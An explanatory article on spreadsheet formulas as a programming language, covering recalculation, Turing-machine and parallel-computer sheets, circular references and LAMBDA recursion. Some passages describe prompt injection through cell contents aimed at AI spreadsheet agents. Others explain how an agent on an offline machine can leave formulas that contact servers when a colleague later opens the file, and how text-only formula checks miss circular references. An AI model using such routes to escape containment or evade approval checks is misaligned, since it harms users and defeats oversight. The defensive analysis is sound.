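# Spreadsheet formulas as a programming language and an attack surface

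## What happens when a cell is edited

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells that hold numbers, text and formulas. Businesses use spreadsheets for budgets, sales records and financial models. The host application, usually Microsoft Excel, Google Sheets or LibreOffice Calc, opens the spreadsheet and calculates its formulas. *Computational Models of Spreadsheet-Development* (Hodnigg, Clermont and Mittermeir, 2008) argues that writing formulas is programming, although the instant display of a result makes it feel more like using a pocket calculator. Microsoft Research calls Excel the most widely used programming language in the world, and estimates that about ten times as many people write its formulas as program in C, C++, C#, Java and Python combined. AI systems that edit spreadsheets also write in this language, and what their edits can trigger depends on how the host application treats a cell.

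### Values, formulas and names

Every cell has an address consisting of a column letter and a row number, so B2 is in the second column and second row. One or more sheets saved together make a workbook. A cell contains either a constant, such as the number 210, or a formula, which the host application evaluates to produce a value. Formulas in Excel always begin with an equals sign. Microsoft's *Overview of formulas in Excel* says they can contain constants, operators such as the plus sign, functions such as SUM, and references. A reference is the address of another cell or range of cells from which the formula takes data. It can also point to another sheet or workbook.

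The text displayed in a cell often differs from both the cell's formula and its exact value. Google's developer page *Cells* lists separate fields for what the user typed in a Google Sheets cell, the resulting value, and the displayed text. In Google's example, A1 holds 1.23, and A2 holds the formula =A1 with a currency format. A program that reads A2 can get "$1.23", the number 1.23 or the formula, depending on which form it requests. The difference between displayed and stored values can mislead even a careful reader. In an example from Microsoft's *Change formula recalculation, iteration, or precision in Excel*, two cells each contain 10.005 and display $10.01, but their sum displays as $20.01 because Excel adds the stored numbers.

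A program that edits a sheet can erase a formula without changing how the sheet looks. If it reads only values, finds 1.23 in A2 and writes 1.23 back, the number replaces the formula, and A2 no longer updates when A1 changes.

Formulas can also exist outside the grid. Microsoft's *Names in formulas* describes defined names, which are labels that stand for a cell, a range, a constant or a formula. A label for a formula is called a named formula, and any cell can use it in place of the full text. Reading every cell in a workbook can therefore miss some of its formulas. Excel lists defined names in a dialog called the Name Manager, but it leaves out names marked as hidden. Named formulas have become more important since Excel gained LAMBDA, a function that defines new functions in the formula language itself.

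### Following one edit

Take three cells. A1 holds the number 10, B1 doubles A1, and C1 adds 5 to B1. Someone then types 15 over the 10.

| Cell | Entry | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10, then 15 | 10 | 15 |
| B1 | =A1*2 | 20 | 30 |
| C1 | =B1+5 | 25 | 35 |

Editing one cell changed three values. Re-evaluating formulas after a change is called recalculation, and Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* describes its stages. Excel records which cells depend on which others in a dependency graph, though Microsoft calls it a tree. When A1 changes, Excel marks every direct and indirect dependent as "dirty", meaning that it needs recalculating. This includes C1, although its formula doesn't mention A1. Excel then evaluates the dirty cells in the order given by a separate list, the calculation chain. The order matters because if Excel evaluated C1 first, it would add 5 to the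 old 20 and C1 would stay at 25.

Excel corrects the order of calculation as it goes. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) studies build systems, the tools that reassemble a program after a programmer changes one of its files, and counts Excel as one "in disguise". In its account, Excel works along the calculation chain until it reaches a cell that needs a value Excel has not yet computed. It then stops calculating that cell, moves the cell that supplies the value ahead of it and resumes from there. Excel starts the next recalculation from the corrected order and saves that order in the workbook file, according to Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata*.

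This flexibility allows dependencies that are not visible in the formulas. The function INDIRECT treats a piece of text as a cell address. In an example from Mokhov and colleagues, A1 holds 10, A2 holds 20 and C1 holds 1, while the formula in B1 joins the letter A to the content of C1 and looks up the cell with that name. B1 returns 10. If C1 changes to 2, B1 returns 20, although its formula mentions neither A1 nor A2. If C1 is itself the result of a long calculation, its value only becomes available partway through recalculation. Excel therefore re-evaluates formulas containing INDIRECT at every recalculation, whatever has changed. Microsoft calls functions treated this way "volatile"; others include NOW, TODAY and RANDBETWEEN.

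Even ordinary dependencies are hard for a person looking at the sheet to follow. Hodnigg and colleagues point out that clicking on a cell shows the addresses it draws on but not the cells that draw on it, so a change may alter results "anywhere". A program that has read only part of a workbook has the same problem, because changing one number can cause Excel to evaluate formulas on a sheet the program never opened.

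According to Microsoft's account of Excel 2013, a user can trigger recalculation by inserting or deleting a row, renaming a worksheet, hiding rows or applying certain filters, as well as by typing. Commands and processes that the user starts count as the user's own actions. Some of these actions seem only to tidy the sheet, but each can make volatile formulas run again.

Excel can also recalculate formulas when a user opens a file. If the current version of Excel created the workbook, it recalculates only the formulas that depend on changed cells, but it normally recalculates everything in a workbook from an earlier version. In manual mode, Excel waits until the user asks it to recalculate, though by default it still recalculates before saving. A formula can therefore run long after someone writes it.

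### Return values and side effects

In the three-cell example, the formulas only produced values for their own cells. Microsoft's *Description of limitations of custom functions in Excel*, written for Excel 2010, states the general rule that a function called by a cell's formula cannot insert, delete or format cells, change another cell's value, rename a sheet or switch the calculation mode. The rule covers both user-written and built-in functions. In newer versions, a function such as FILTER can fill neighbouring cells, but only with the values it returns.

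The rule protects the workbook and Excel's settings, but it does not cover what happens elsewhere while a function obtains its value. SUM needs only the cells it adds up, whereas WEBSERVICE has to contact a server to get the value it returns. That request is a side effect, which is anything a formula causes beyond the value it returns. Deleting the formula afterwards does not undo the request, since the server has already received it. Some formulas could also start other programs, at least under older settings.

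A formula can carry out a huge calculation without affecting anything outside its cell, while a one-line formula that computes almost nothing can send a cell's content to a stranger. The functions a formula calls are therefore a much better guide to whether it is dangerous than its length or complexity.

### Where the evaluation happens

Doubling 15 gives 30 on any machine, but if a formula has side effects, the machine that evaluates it helps determine whose network connection and files the formula can reach.

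Desktop Excel evaluates formulas on the user's own computer. According to Google, Sheets did all its calculation on the server when it began in 2006, but its engine has run in the user's browser since 2013. Microsoft's *Calc.ts in Excel for the web* (mid-2020) explains that Excel for the web also began by evaluating every formula in the cloud and sending the results to the browser, and that network delays sometimes made it slow. Early versions of a browser engine went live in 2018, and by mid-2020 it could evaluate more than 99% of formulas. Even when the engine runs in the browser, the provider's servers could still make a formula's web requests, so each function that fetches outside data needs to be checked separately to see where its requests come from.

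Programmers often create spreadsheets with code libraries that write the file directly, without opening Excel, so there may be no calculation engine involved. One such library, XlsxWriter, does not calculate a formula's result, according to its *Working with Formulas*. It stores 0 as the result and sets a flag in the file so that the host application will recalculate every formula on opening. Another library, openpyxl, "never evaluates formula", according to its *Simple Formualae*.

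Running an AI system on a machine with no internet access therefore does not contain it fully if it can produce workbooks through such a library. A formula that contacts a server will do nothing on that machine, but it stays in the file. When a colleague opens the workbook on a laptop with an internet connection, the host application evaluates the formula and can contact the server.

Inspecting the file without a calculation engine is also an unreliable check. A program that cannot calculate, such as some PDF converters, will display the stored 0. XlsxWriter also lets the programmer supply a result to store next to the formula, but the library does no calculation, so it cannot check whether the two agree. By contrast, ClosedXML's *Formula calculation* describes a library that has an engine and recalculates a dirty formula whenever a program requests the cell's current value, so just reading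 a cell can cause an evaluation.

### What different files can hold

People exchange spreadsheets in several file formats, which differ in what they can store. The simplest common one is CSV (comma-separated values), a text file with commas between the cells. According to Microsoft, when Excel saves a workbook as CSV, it exports only the data on the active sheet, without formulas or formatting. But the application that opens the file interprets the text, and it may treat an entry that starts with an equals sign as a formula.

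SYLK, an older format, saves the values and formulas of the active worksheet, along with limited formatting, according to Microsoft's *Excel formatting and features that are not transferred to other file formats*.

Besides cells, a workbook file can contain external data connections, links to other files, macro sheets and a VBA project, according to Microsoft's *2.1.7.61 Workbook*, part of the specification for Excel's binary format. VBA, or Visual Basic for Applications, is the scripting language of Microsoft Office, so a spreadsheet received by email may contain software as well as data. VBA scripts are exempt from the rule that limits functions in cells, and Microsoft directs users to them for any change to the Excel environment.

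### What a spreadsheet agent can do

A spreadsheet agent is an AI system that reads and edits spreadsheets by requesting operations called tools. The basic tools read a range of cells, write to a range and change formatting. Google offers much the same operations to any program through its Sheets API.

According to Google, each write through the Sheets API has to specify how Google Sheets should treat the input. With RAW, Google Sheets stores =1+2 as a string of four characters. With USER_ENTERED, it parses the input as if a person had typed it, and the cell shows 3. An agent whose tool uses USER_ENTERED can write formulas, and hence programs, even if the developer thought of the tool as a way to fill in numbers.

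Claude for Excel, an add-in from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical commercial agent. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* explains that the add-in reads the cells, formulas and tab structure of the user's open workbook. It can change inputs, write formulas, sort and filter data, edit charts and pivot tables, and apply formatting. It highlights the cells it has changed and warns the user before it overwrites existing data. It cannot handle macros or VBA, though it accepts .xlsm files, which can contain them. Users can also connect it to their other tools, which extends its reach beyond editing cells.

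Anthropic warns of prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. A language model receives both the user's request and the cell contents as text, and it may fail to tell them apart. In a spreadsheet, the instructions can be hidden in a cell, a formula or a comment. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless-looking template from an outside party that contains an order to "modify these financial records". Its own tests found edge cases in which such manipulation worked. The company advises against using the add-in with any file from an untrusted source, including vendor files and downloaded templates. This advice is hard to follow, since many of the files spreadsheet users handle come from other people.

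A common safeguard is the approval prompt, a dialog in which the user allows or blocks an agent's action before it happens. Anthropic's list of what triggers the prompt in Claude for Excel includes WEBSERVICE and other functions that fetch outside data, functions that access files, and Dynamic Data Exchange, an old Windows protocol that could make Excel start another program. The list also includes INDIRECT, which only looks up a cell. This makes sense because a user who reads the formula cannot always tell which cell it will look up.

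Without connectors or other extras, an agent can only read, write and format cells. The effects it can cause depend on what a formula can compute, which limits how complex a program the agent can leave in a sheet, and on what a formula can affect when a host application evaluates it, perhaps days later and on someone else's computer.

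## What formulas could compute before LAMBDA

Many calculations need to repeat a step until some condition holds. Before Microsoft announced LAMBDA in December 2020, Excel's formula language had no construct for this. A formula could make decisions with functions such as IF, but formula authors had to write out every repetition. Microsoft's *Worksheet and workbook specifications and limits* lists limits of 8,192 characters per formula and 64 levels of nested functions, so authors soon reached a limit. They could avoid this by giving each repetition its own cell. A formula in row 5 takes the result in row 4 one step further, a copy in row 6 takes it another step, and so on down the sheet.

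### A Turing machine in rows

In 2013 the computer scientist Felienne Hermans and the developer Daan van Berkel used this method to build a Turing machine from Excel formulas. Alan Turing described the device in 1936 to investigate the limits of computation, and it is now one of the foundational models of computer science, according to De Mol's *Turing Machines* (2018). It has a strip of tape divided into squares, each blank or holding a symbol, and a head that rests on one square. The machine is in one of a fixed number of states. Each entry in a table gives, for one combination of state and symbol, what to write on the square, whether to move the head left or right, and the next state. The machine halts when the table has no entry for the current combination. With a suitable table and enough tape, it can carry out any calculation that a computer can.

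A Turing machine overwrites its tape, but a formula cannot change any other cell, so Hermans and van Berkel put the starting tape in the first row and the tape after each step in the next row down. Column A records which column the head is on, column B records the state, and the tape starts in column C. The transitions are on a separate worksheet, in a range named StateTable, whose first column joins a state and a symbol into a single search key.

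Three kinds of formula then run the machine. This one, in C5, works out the symbol on a square:

`=IF(COLUMN(C5)=A4, IFERROR(VLOOKUP(B4&"-"&C4, StateTable, 4, FALSE), C4), C4)`

If the head was not on column C in the previous row, the square keeps its old symbol. If it was, VLOOKUP searches StateTable for the old state and symbol and returns the symbol to write from the fourth column. When the search finds nothing, IFERROR keeps the old symbol. The state formula uses INDEX to fetch the symbol under the head, then works the same way but returns the entry in the sixth column. The head-position formula gets an R or an L from the fifth column, converts it to 1 or −1 with a second lookup table, and adds that to the old position.

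Two transitions are enough to add 1 to a number written as a row of 1s. In the state "go", the machine leaves each 1 as it is and moves right. At the first blank it writes a 1, moves right and enters the state "stop". Starting from 2, the sheet looks like this:

| Row | A (head) | B (state) | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | go | 1 | 1 | _ |
| 5 | 4 | go | 1 | 1 | _ |
| 6 | 5 | go | 1 | 1 | _ |
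| 7 | 6 | stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Row 8 and every later row repeat row 7 because StateTable has no entry for "stop". The last filled row therefore also contains the answer, if there are enough rows for the machine to halt.

Building the general machine took about an hour. Friends then dared the pair to make it calculate powers, which took another four hours. The new table had 39 states and 81 transitions. To raise A to the power B, the machine puts a single 1 at the end of the tape, multiplies it by A, crosses off one of the 1s in B, and repeats until none are left. Computing 3 to the power 3 takes 1,832 steps. The formulas in Hermans's account cover 169 columns, and at that width 1,832 rows contain about 310,000 formulas. The ordinary formula =3^3 gives the same answer immediately, but the machine's three kinds of formula can also run any other table of transitions.

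If a sheet already contains such a Turing machine, an agent whose tool stores everything as plain constants can still reprogram it by changing the table, which is ordinary data apart from the column of search keys. Few workbooks contain a Turing machine, but many contain lookup tables that control what their formulas do, and an agent can change that behavior without writing a formula.

In the talk *Spreadsheets are Code*, Hermans later cited the machine as proof that spreadsheets are Turing complete. Microsoft Research disagrees because the number of rows limits the number of steps the machine can run.

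### Filling as a way to run a program

Jerzy Tyszkiewicz's *The Power of Spreadsheet Computations* (2013) worked out how much a sheet of a given size can compute. Spreadsheets are hard to compare with other programs partly because a program accepts input of any length, while a sheet with formulas in 100 rows handles 100 rows of data. Users deal with this by filling, which means selecting some formulas and dragging the corner of the selection. The host application then copies the formulas into the new area and adjusts their references. If B1 contains =A1*2, filling down puts =A2*2 in B2. Tyszkiewicz treats the few original formulas as the program and filling as running it on a larger input.

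For the mathematics, Tyszkiewicz assumes an infinite grid and numbers of any size, and excludes macros because a cell that uses one only displays the result of a program written in another language. What a sheet can compute then depends on its dimensions and on which cells its formulas refer to. A sheet is *row-directed* if every formula refers only to rows above its own, and *row-organized* if every range that a formula refers to is horizontal. Neither condition applies to references to the input data, and filling a formula into other cells preserves both. The Hermans and van Berkel machine meets both conditions, because the formulas in each row use only data from the row above and from the lookup tables, which count as input.

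In a row-directed sheet, no cell depends on another cell in the same row. Once the rows above have been calculated, a computer with enough processors could calculate the whole row at once, so Tyszkiewicz compares such sheets to a parallel computer.

### A parallel computer in 19 formulas

The comparison uses a theoretical model called the parallel random access machine, or PRAM. It has a shared memory and any number of processors, each with its own number. All processors run the same program, one instruction per step. Each instruction copies a number, does arithmetic on two numbers, writes to the shared memory, or jumps to another line if one number is smaller than another. Each processor keeps its own place in the program and has three private storage slots, so processors can execute different instructions at the same time. If several write to the same memory cell at once, only the write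 from the lowest-numbered processor takes effect. Even a single processor can compute anything a Turing machine can.

Tyszkiewicz built a row-directed, row-organized sheet that simulates any such machine with as many memory cells as processors. It starts with 19 formulas in a single column. Nine set up a processor, and ten carry out one step. The user pastes the PRAM's program into a separate area, fills the column to the right to create more processors, and fills the last ten rows downward to run more steps. Each block of ten cells then describes one processor and its memory cell at one moment. The bottom ten rows give the machine's final state.

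Writing to memory was the difficult part of the simulation, since a formula can set only its own cell. A processor therefore puts the destination and the value in its own column, and the formula for the destination cell looks them up. To store 7 in memory cell 5, for example, processor 3 puts 5 in the address row of its column and 7 in the value row. The formula for memory cell 5 uses MATCH to find the 5 in the third position of the address row, then fetches the 7 with INDEX. If several processors write to the same cell, MATCH returns the leftmost hit, so the lowest-numbered processor's value is stored, as the model requires.

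The simulation shows that a sheet of this kind with *c* columns and *r* rows can do whatever a PRAM with *c* processors does in about *r*/10 steps. Tyszkiewicz also proves an upper limit on the power of these sheets. A PRAM with *c* processors can calculate any row-directed, row-organized sheet of that size in time at most proportional to *r* log *c*, even if it forbids simultaneous writes to the same memory cell. The method assigns one processor to each column and calculates the sheet row by row. After each row, the processors sort its values so that a later search can halve the remaining candidates at every comparison. Searching 16,384 cells this way takes about 14 comparisons, and doubling the number of columns adds one more.

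The two bounds are close enough that Tyszkiewicz calls these sheets and PRAMs almost equivalent in power. It also follows that the 19-formula sheet is universal for its class. A user can translate any other row-directed, row-organized sheet into a PRAM program, paste the program into the 19-formula sheet and get the same results, though this requires a logarithmic increase in the number of rows.

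More processors do not speed up every sheet, however. Tyszkiewicz shows this with the circuit value problem, where the task is to find the value of the last line in a list of logical statements. Each line can use earlier results. For example, line 2 might be "true and false", line 3 "true or line 2", and line 4 "not line 3". Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that no parallel machine can solve long lists dramatically faster than by working through them one line at a time. Ordinary formulas can solve these lists, so there is probably no way to calculate every sheet quickly in parallel. Excel by default uses all of a computer's processors for recalculation, but a long chain of formulas, each needing the previous result, leaves most of them idle.

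### How far the grid reaches

Excel's grid has 1,048,576 rows and 16,384 columns. The 19-formula sheet uses ten rows for setup and ten more for each step, so it can simulate up to 104,856 steps on 16,384 processors. A simulation of that size would fill the grid with about 17 billion formulas, and Tyszkiewicz expected it to be extremely slow and to need a great deal of memory.

A variant with 21 starting formulas drops the row-directed condition. When it simulates fewer processors than there are columns, it uses the spare columns to run more steps. With a single processor, it can run for roughly 1.7 billion steps.

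| Sheet | Space per step | Maximum on one Excel worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| Hermans and van Berkel | 1 row | about 1 million steps, with a tape of 16,382 squares |
| Tyszkiewicz, 19 formulas | 10 rows | 104,856 steps on 16,384 processors |
| Tyszkiewicz, 21 formulas, one processor | 10 cells | about 1.7 billion steps |

The sheet can run out of columns before it runs out of rows. The Turing machine writes 2 to the power 14 as 16,384 ones, two more than its tape can hold.

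These limits depend on the version and the file format. Office Watch's *Excel the full history of rows and columns* gives the grid of Excel 97 to Excel 2003 as 65,536 rows by 256 columns, which would cut the 19-formula sheet to about 6,500 steps on 256 processors. Newer versions use the smaller grid when they open a file in the old .xls format. But a workbook can have as many sheets as memory allows, so a computation that reaches the bottom of one sheet can continue at the top of the next.

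Some large computations, such as predicting the next word fragment with a language model, suit a grid well because they need only a fixed number of steps. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT's ancestor GPT-2 jammed into 1.25GB Excel sheet* describes a workbook in which the developer Ishan Anand reproduced GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Anand made it after LAMBDA became available, so it does not prove what older versions of Excel could do, but it gives an idea of how large a program people have fitted into a workbook.

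An agent that can write formulas and fill a range could build a general-purpose computer in a sheet with very few edits. On its own, that computer would only use up processing time, memory and disk space, because functions such as IF, MATCH and INDEX have no side effects. A long computation takes up a large block of cells, so anyone who lists the workbook's formulas can easily find it.

### Repetition without extra rows

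Excel can also repeat a calculation with far fewer cells by using a circular reference. This is a formula that depends on its own result, either directly, as when D3 contains =D1+D2+D3, or through other cells. Excel normally displays a warning and doesn't complete the calculation, but a user can switch on iterative calculation, which makes Excel recalculate the formulas repeatedly. By default, Excel stops after 100 passes, or once values change by less than 0.001, according to Microsoft's *Remove or allow a circular reference in Excel*. The user can raise the number of passes to 32,767.

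If A1 contains 9 and A2 contains =(A1+A2)/10, A2 starts at 0 and becomes 0.9, then 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. The fourth change is only 0.0009, which is small enough for Excel to stop. An archived Microsoft support article adds a second circular formula, =D1+1 in cell D1. Its value grows by 1 on every pass, so Excel runs all 100 passes each time the user presses F9 to recalculate. D1 is now a counter that keeps its last value, which an ordinary formula cannot do.

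With memory of this kind, a hobbyist known as Inkbox built a 16-bit processor in Excel. *Excel 16-Bit CPU*, the project's documentation, lists 128 kilobytes of memory and a display of 128 by 128 cells. The user has to enable iterative calculation and set the maximum to one pass. Each recalculation then advances the processor's clock. TechSpot reported that the processor runs at three cycles per second and uses no Visual Basic. Bild reports in *A New Formula for a RISC CPU* that a simpler successor reached 12 to 14 cycles per second in a spreadsheet 4% of the size. Both processors reuse the same cells for as long as recalculation continues, whereas the Turing machine needs a new row for every step.

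Tyszkiewicz also built a circular version of the parallel computer, which can run longer without extra rows. The theorems nevertheless exclude circular references. With them, Excel may recalculate a cell many times, so the size of a sheet no longer indicates how much work it does, and "above" loses its meaning when formulas depend on one another in a loop.

The result can also depend on the order in which Excel calculates the cells. In Tyszkiewicz's example, A2 and B2 both start at 0, and each changes to 1 if A1 is 1 and the other is still 0. When someone enters 1 in A1, whichever cell Excel calculates first changes to 1 and keeps the other at 0, and the formulas don't determine which cell comes first.

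Calculation order causes problems for people who build circular sheets. Office Watch's *Make your own CPU using Excel* reports that Inkbox had to rearrange the processor's sheets to suit the order in which Excel calculates. In eieio.games' *A real-time game that runs in a Google Sheet*, some values updated before the circular reference they depended on had resolved, and the developer added a third checkbox so that players could force another update.

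Circular references also have ordinary uses in finance, where the interest on an overdraft affects the cash balance, which in turn determines the overdraft. *Excel: A Financial Modelling System* (2026) recommends confining such loops to a separate sheet, because accidental ones are harder to find once iterative calculation is on, and errors can go unnoticed. Microsoft advises keeping iterative calculation off in most worksheets.

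An agent that can only edit cells can write a circular formula but cannot switch on iterative calculation, which is a setting in the host application. In desktop Excel, this setting applies to every open workbook, so a user who enables it for one financial model also allows circular formulas in any other open file. An agent that produces whole files can also specify this setting, since the .xlsx format has a field for it.

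*MBABench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial spreadsheet tasks, tells agents that use its own tools not to create circular references, and the tool server blocks attempts to do so. A block that only inspects the text of formulas would miss some circular references, because OFFSET, like INDIRECT, determines which cell to refer to during calculation. Tyszkiewicz points out that it is therefore impossible to tell beforehand whether a sheet that uses OFFSET will contain a circular reference.

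## How LAMBDA lets a formula compute anything

With LAMBDA, a single formula can define a function that calls itself until a condition holds. Circular references can also repeat a calculation, but only while iterative calculation is on. LAMBDA doesn't depend on that setting, so an agent that can only edit cells can still write a formula that repeats a calculation.

### Naming a value and naming a function

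The simpler half of this machinery is LET, which Microsoft released in March 2020. It gives names to intermediate results inside a formula:

`=LET(net, B2-C2, IF(net>0, net*0.2, 0))`

Excel subtracts C2 from B2 once, stores the result as "net" and uses it twice. In *Excel as a Turing-complete Functional Programming Environment*, Bartholomew (2023) contrasts this with a defined name, whose formula Excel evaluates again wherever the name occurs. The names in a LET exist only inside that formula. Hatmaker (2023) points out in *Reducing Errors in Excel Models with Component-Based Software Engineering* that they never appear in the Name Manager, so anyone looking for them has to read the cell.

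LAMBDA leaves some of a formula's values open. Its last argument is a calculation, and the arguments before it are parameters, which stand for values that come later. Microsoft Research gives the example of the longest side of a right-angled triangle:

`=LAMBDA(X, Y, SQRT(X*X+Y*Y))`

Entered in a cell, this formula returns the error #CALC! because X and Y have no values. With (3,4) added at the end, it returns 5. Most people store the LAMBDA in the Name Manager under a name such as PYTHAGORAS, and any cell in the workbook can then contain =PYTHAGORAS(3,4). Excel allows up to 253 parameters. Google Sheets calls these stored functions "named functions" and has a separate menu for them.

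Jones (2020), in *Announcing LAMBDA*, introduced the feature with a column of station IDs that each contain a state code. Extracting the code takes a long formula that the user copies into every row, so any mistake has to be corrected in every copy. If the same logic is stored under the name GETLOCATION, one correction fixes every row. An agent whose tools can edit names can therefore change the results of a thousand cells with one edit, without changing the formulas in those cells.

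### A function that calls itself

A function is recursive if its definition contains a call to itself. Jones demonstrated this with REPLACECHARS, which removes a list of unwanted characters from a text. A slightly shorter version of it looks like this:

```
=LAMBDA(text, unwanted,
   IF(LEN(unwanted)=0, text,
      REPLACECHARS(
         SUBSTITUTE(text, LEFT(unwanted), ""),
         MID(unwanted, 2, LEN(unwanted)))))
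```

Suppose the text is 12#4-7 and the unwanted characters are # and the hyphen. The first call deletes the #, then calls REPLACECHARS again with 124-7 and a list containing only the hyphen. The second call deletes the hyphen and passes on 1247 with an empty list. The third call returns 1247 because the list is empty. Before LAMBDA, an author could nest one SUBSTITUTE inside another for each unwanted character, but had to decide in advance how many there might be.

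The IF can stop the recursion only because Excel skips the branch it doesn't need. An article from the accountants' institute ICAEW warns against using IFS, a function that tests several conditions in turn, instead. Excel evaluates every argument of IFS before choosing among them, so it makes the recursive call even when the stopping condition holds, and the calculation never ends.

### Recursion without a name

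REPLACECHARS can call itself because its name is already in the Name Manager when Excel runs it. But with LET, Excel has to finish building the function before it can attach the name, so calling that name inside the function returns the #NAME? error. ICAEW's solution is to pass the function to itself as an extra argument.

The following formula uses this method to count steps in the Collatz procedure. The procedure starts from a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until the number is 1.

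```
=LET(Collatz,
   LAMBDA(self, n, steps,
      IF(n=1, steps,
         self(self, IF(MOD(n,2)=0, n/2, 3*n+1), steps+1))),
   Collatz(Collatz, 27, 0))
```

Of the LAMBDA's three parameters, "self" holds the function, "n" holds the current number, and "steps" holds the count so far. The last line starts the calculation by calling Collatz with itself, the number 27 and a count of zero. The name Collatz never appears inside the LAMBDA. To run again, the function calls whatever "self" contains and passes "self" on so that the next call can do the same.

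With 5 in place of 27, Excel makes six calls:

| Call | n | steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |

In the sixth call n is 1, so the function returns 5.

It is hard to tell from the starting number how long the calculation will take. The procedure needs 10 steps from 26, 111 from 27, and 18 from 28. Excel limits formulas to 64 nested levels, so a formula with the repetitions written out by hand would work for 26 and 28 but fail for 27.

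One of the early stress tests of LAMBDA at Microsoft was a more general form of this trick, the fixed-point combinator. A fixed point of a function is a value that the function returns unchanged, as doubling does with 0. Take a function F whose input is itself a function, f. F returns a new function, which gives 1 when n is 0 and n × f(n − 1) otherwise. If f computes factorials correctly, then F(f) computes them too, so the factorial function is a fixed point of F. The combinator, Z, produces this fixed point from F:

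Z(F) = F(Z(F))

F does not refer to itself. Z supplies another copy of F whenever the calculation needs another level of recursion. But a host application normally evaluates a function's arguments before calling it, which here would mean expanding Z(F) forever. Microsoft Research therefore used the "call-by-value" version of the combinator, which wraps the self-call in another LAMBDA to postpone it until there is a number to work on.

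The combinator is mainly of theoretical interest, since a named LAMBDA is much easier to write. It proves that LAMBDA alone is enough for recursion, even in a host application that cannot store names.

### From sheet-defined functions to LAMBDA

*Calc Intelligence*, Microsoft Research's timeline of the project behind LAMBDA, traces the work to a 2003 paper by Simon Peyton Jones, Margaret Burnett and Alan Blackwell on sheet-defined functions. To make one, a user lays out a calculation in ordinary cells, then marks some cells as the inputs and others as the output. The appeal is that people can define functions the way they already build spreadsheets.

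Peyton Jones, a major contributor to the programming language Haskell, looked for a way to be useful at Microsoft and settled on Excel. Its formulas already resembled the languages he studied, but InfoQ's *The Excel Formula Language Is Now Turing-Complete* quotes him calling the language "terribly limited", because users could call only the 600 or so functions that Microsoft had built in. The Calc Intelligence team in Cambridge worked with Excel's engineers on data types, formulas that return whole arrays, LET and then LAMBDA. The team was still publishing research on sheet-defined functions in August 2020, but users first got the version that fits in a single formula.

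Microsoft released LAMBDA to beta testers on December 3, 2020. Mike James, who wrote a book on programming theory, called it "an academic curiosity" in a comment that InfoQ reprinted. The researchers answered that only the person who writes a LAMBDA needs extra skill, and colleagues can just call it. This is true, but it also means that people will run functions they have never read.

LAMBDA became generally available on February 8, 2022, along with an add-in for writing longer functions (Gross, 2022, *Announcing LAMBDAs to Production and Advanced Formula Environment, A Microsoft Garage Project*). The add-in can import whole libraries of functions from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Hatmaker wants financial modelers to build their workbooks mostly from such libraries, arguing that well-tested components contain fewer errors.

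Zoho Sheet followed with LAMBDA in 2021, according to Zoho's *Perform customized calculations with the new LAMBDA functions!*. Google Sheets added LAMBDA and named functions in August 2022, and Google's *Adding more flexibility to functions in Sheets* (2022) stated that administrators had no control for switching named functions off. LibreOffice Calc has LET, but a request for LAMBDA, Colin's *Add function LAMBDA for interoperability with MS Excel* (2020), was still open in May 2024 with no developer assigned. Colin filed it five days after Microsoft announced LAMBDA. A user who opened an Excel workbook with LAMBDAs in LibreOffice reported errors everywhere, so a workbook that works in one application can fail in another.

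### How deep the recursion can go

Each call in a recursion stays open until the call it made returns. The host application stores the open calls in a reserved area of memory called a stack. When the stack is full, Excel stops the calculation and returns the error #NUM!.

According to ICAEW, Excel's stack had 1,024 places in 2021, and the maximum recursion depth was 1,024 divided by one more than the number of parameters. The Collatz counter has three parameters, so it could go about 1,024/4 = 256 calls deep. Starting from 27, it makes 112 calls, one for each of the 111 steps and one more to return the answer. Starting from 6,171, it takes 261 steps and needs 262 calls, slightly over the limit.

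The figure of 256 is approximate. The forum user tboulden (2021), in *LAMBDA*, tested the rule by adding unused parameters to a function that builds a list by recursion. The length of the list came close to the predicted limit when there were many parameters, but was further off with one, two or three, and tboulden couldn't explain why. Because 6171 is so near the limit, only a test in the 2021 version would settle the matter.

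The counter could recurse somewhat deeper if it were defined in the Name Manager, because it could then call itself by name and would no longer need the "self" parameter. That leaves two parameters and raises the recursion limit to about 341, which is enough for 6171.

Gross announced in February 2022 that Microsoft had raised the limit 16-fold, and demonstrated this by recursively reversing a 3,200-character text. In August 2025 a user replied to tboulden that the stack limit had gone up "a few times" and was now 16,380 divided by one more than the number of LAMBDA and LET parameters. Microsoft hasn't published the 16,380 figure, but it is almost exactly 16 times 1,024. That rule allows the Collatz counter about 4,095 calls, or 3,276 if the one name that LET defines also counts as a parameter.

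Google doesn't publish a number either. Its *Create & use named functions* attributes the error "Calculation limit was reached" to a formula that takes too long or uses too much memory. The community reference sheets.wiki gives a limit of 10,000 recursive calls per cell, based on users' measurements.

| Host application | Approximate depth for the three-parameter counter | From 27 (112 calls) | From 6171 (262 calls) |
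|---|---|---|---|
| Excel, 2021 | 256 | fits | just over |
| Excel, 2025 | 4,095 | fits | fits |
| Google Sheets | 10,000 | fits | fits |

These limits restrict how deep a recursion goes, but not how much work it does. ICAEW defined a function for Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of two numbers in the row above. Each call makes two more calls, so an extra row can double the work. A number in row 30 took about 55 seconds to calculate, although the recursion was only about 30 levels deep. Excel's built-in function COMBIN gives the same number instantly, and ICAEW also found a recursive definition that needs only one call per level. An agent that chooses an inefficient definition can accidentally freeze a colleague's workbook with a short formula.

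### MAP, REDUCE and SCAN

Most repetition in spreadsheets is simpler than the Collatz procedure. The user wants to do something with every item in a list. *New LAMBDA functions available in Excel* (Gross, 2021) introduced the LAMBDA helper functions for this purpose in July 2021. Each takes an array and a LAMBDA, and applies the LAMBDA to each part of the array in turn.

| Formula | Result |
|---|---|
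| `=MAP({1,2,3,4}, LAMBDA(x, x*2))` | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| `=REDUCE(0, {1,2,3,4}, LAMBDA(total, x, total+x))` | 10 |
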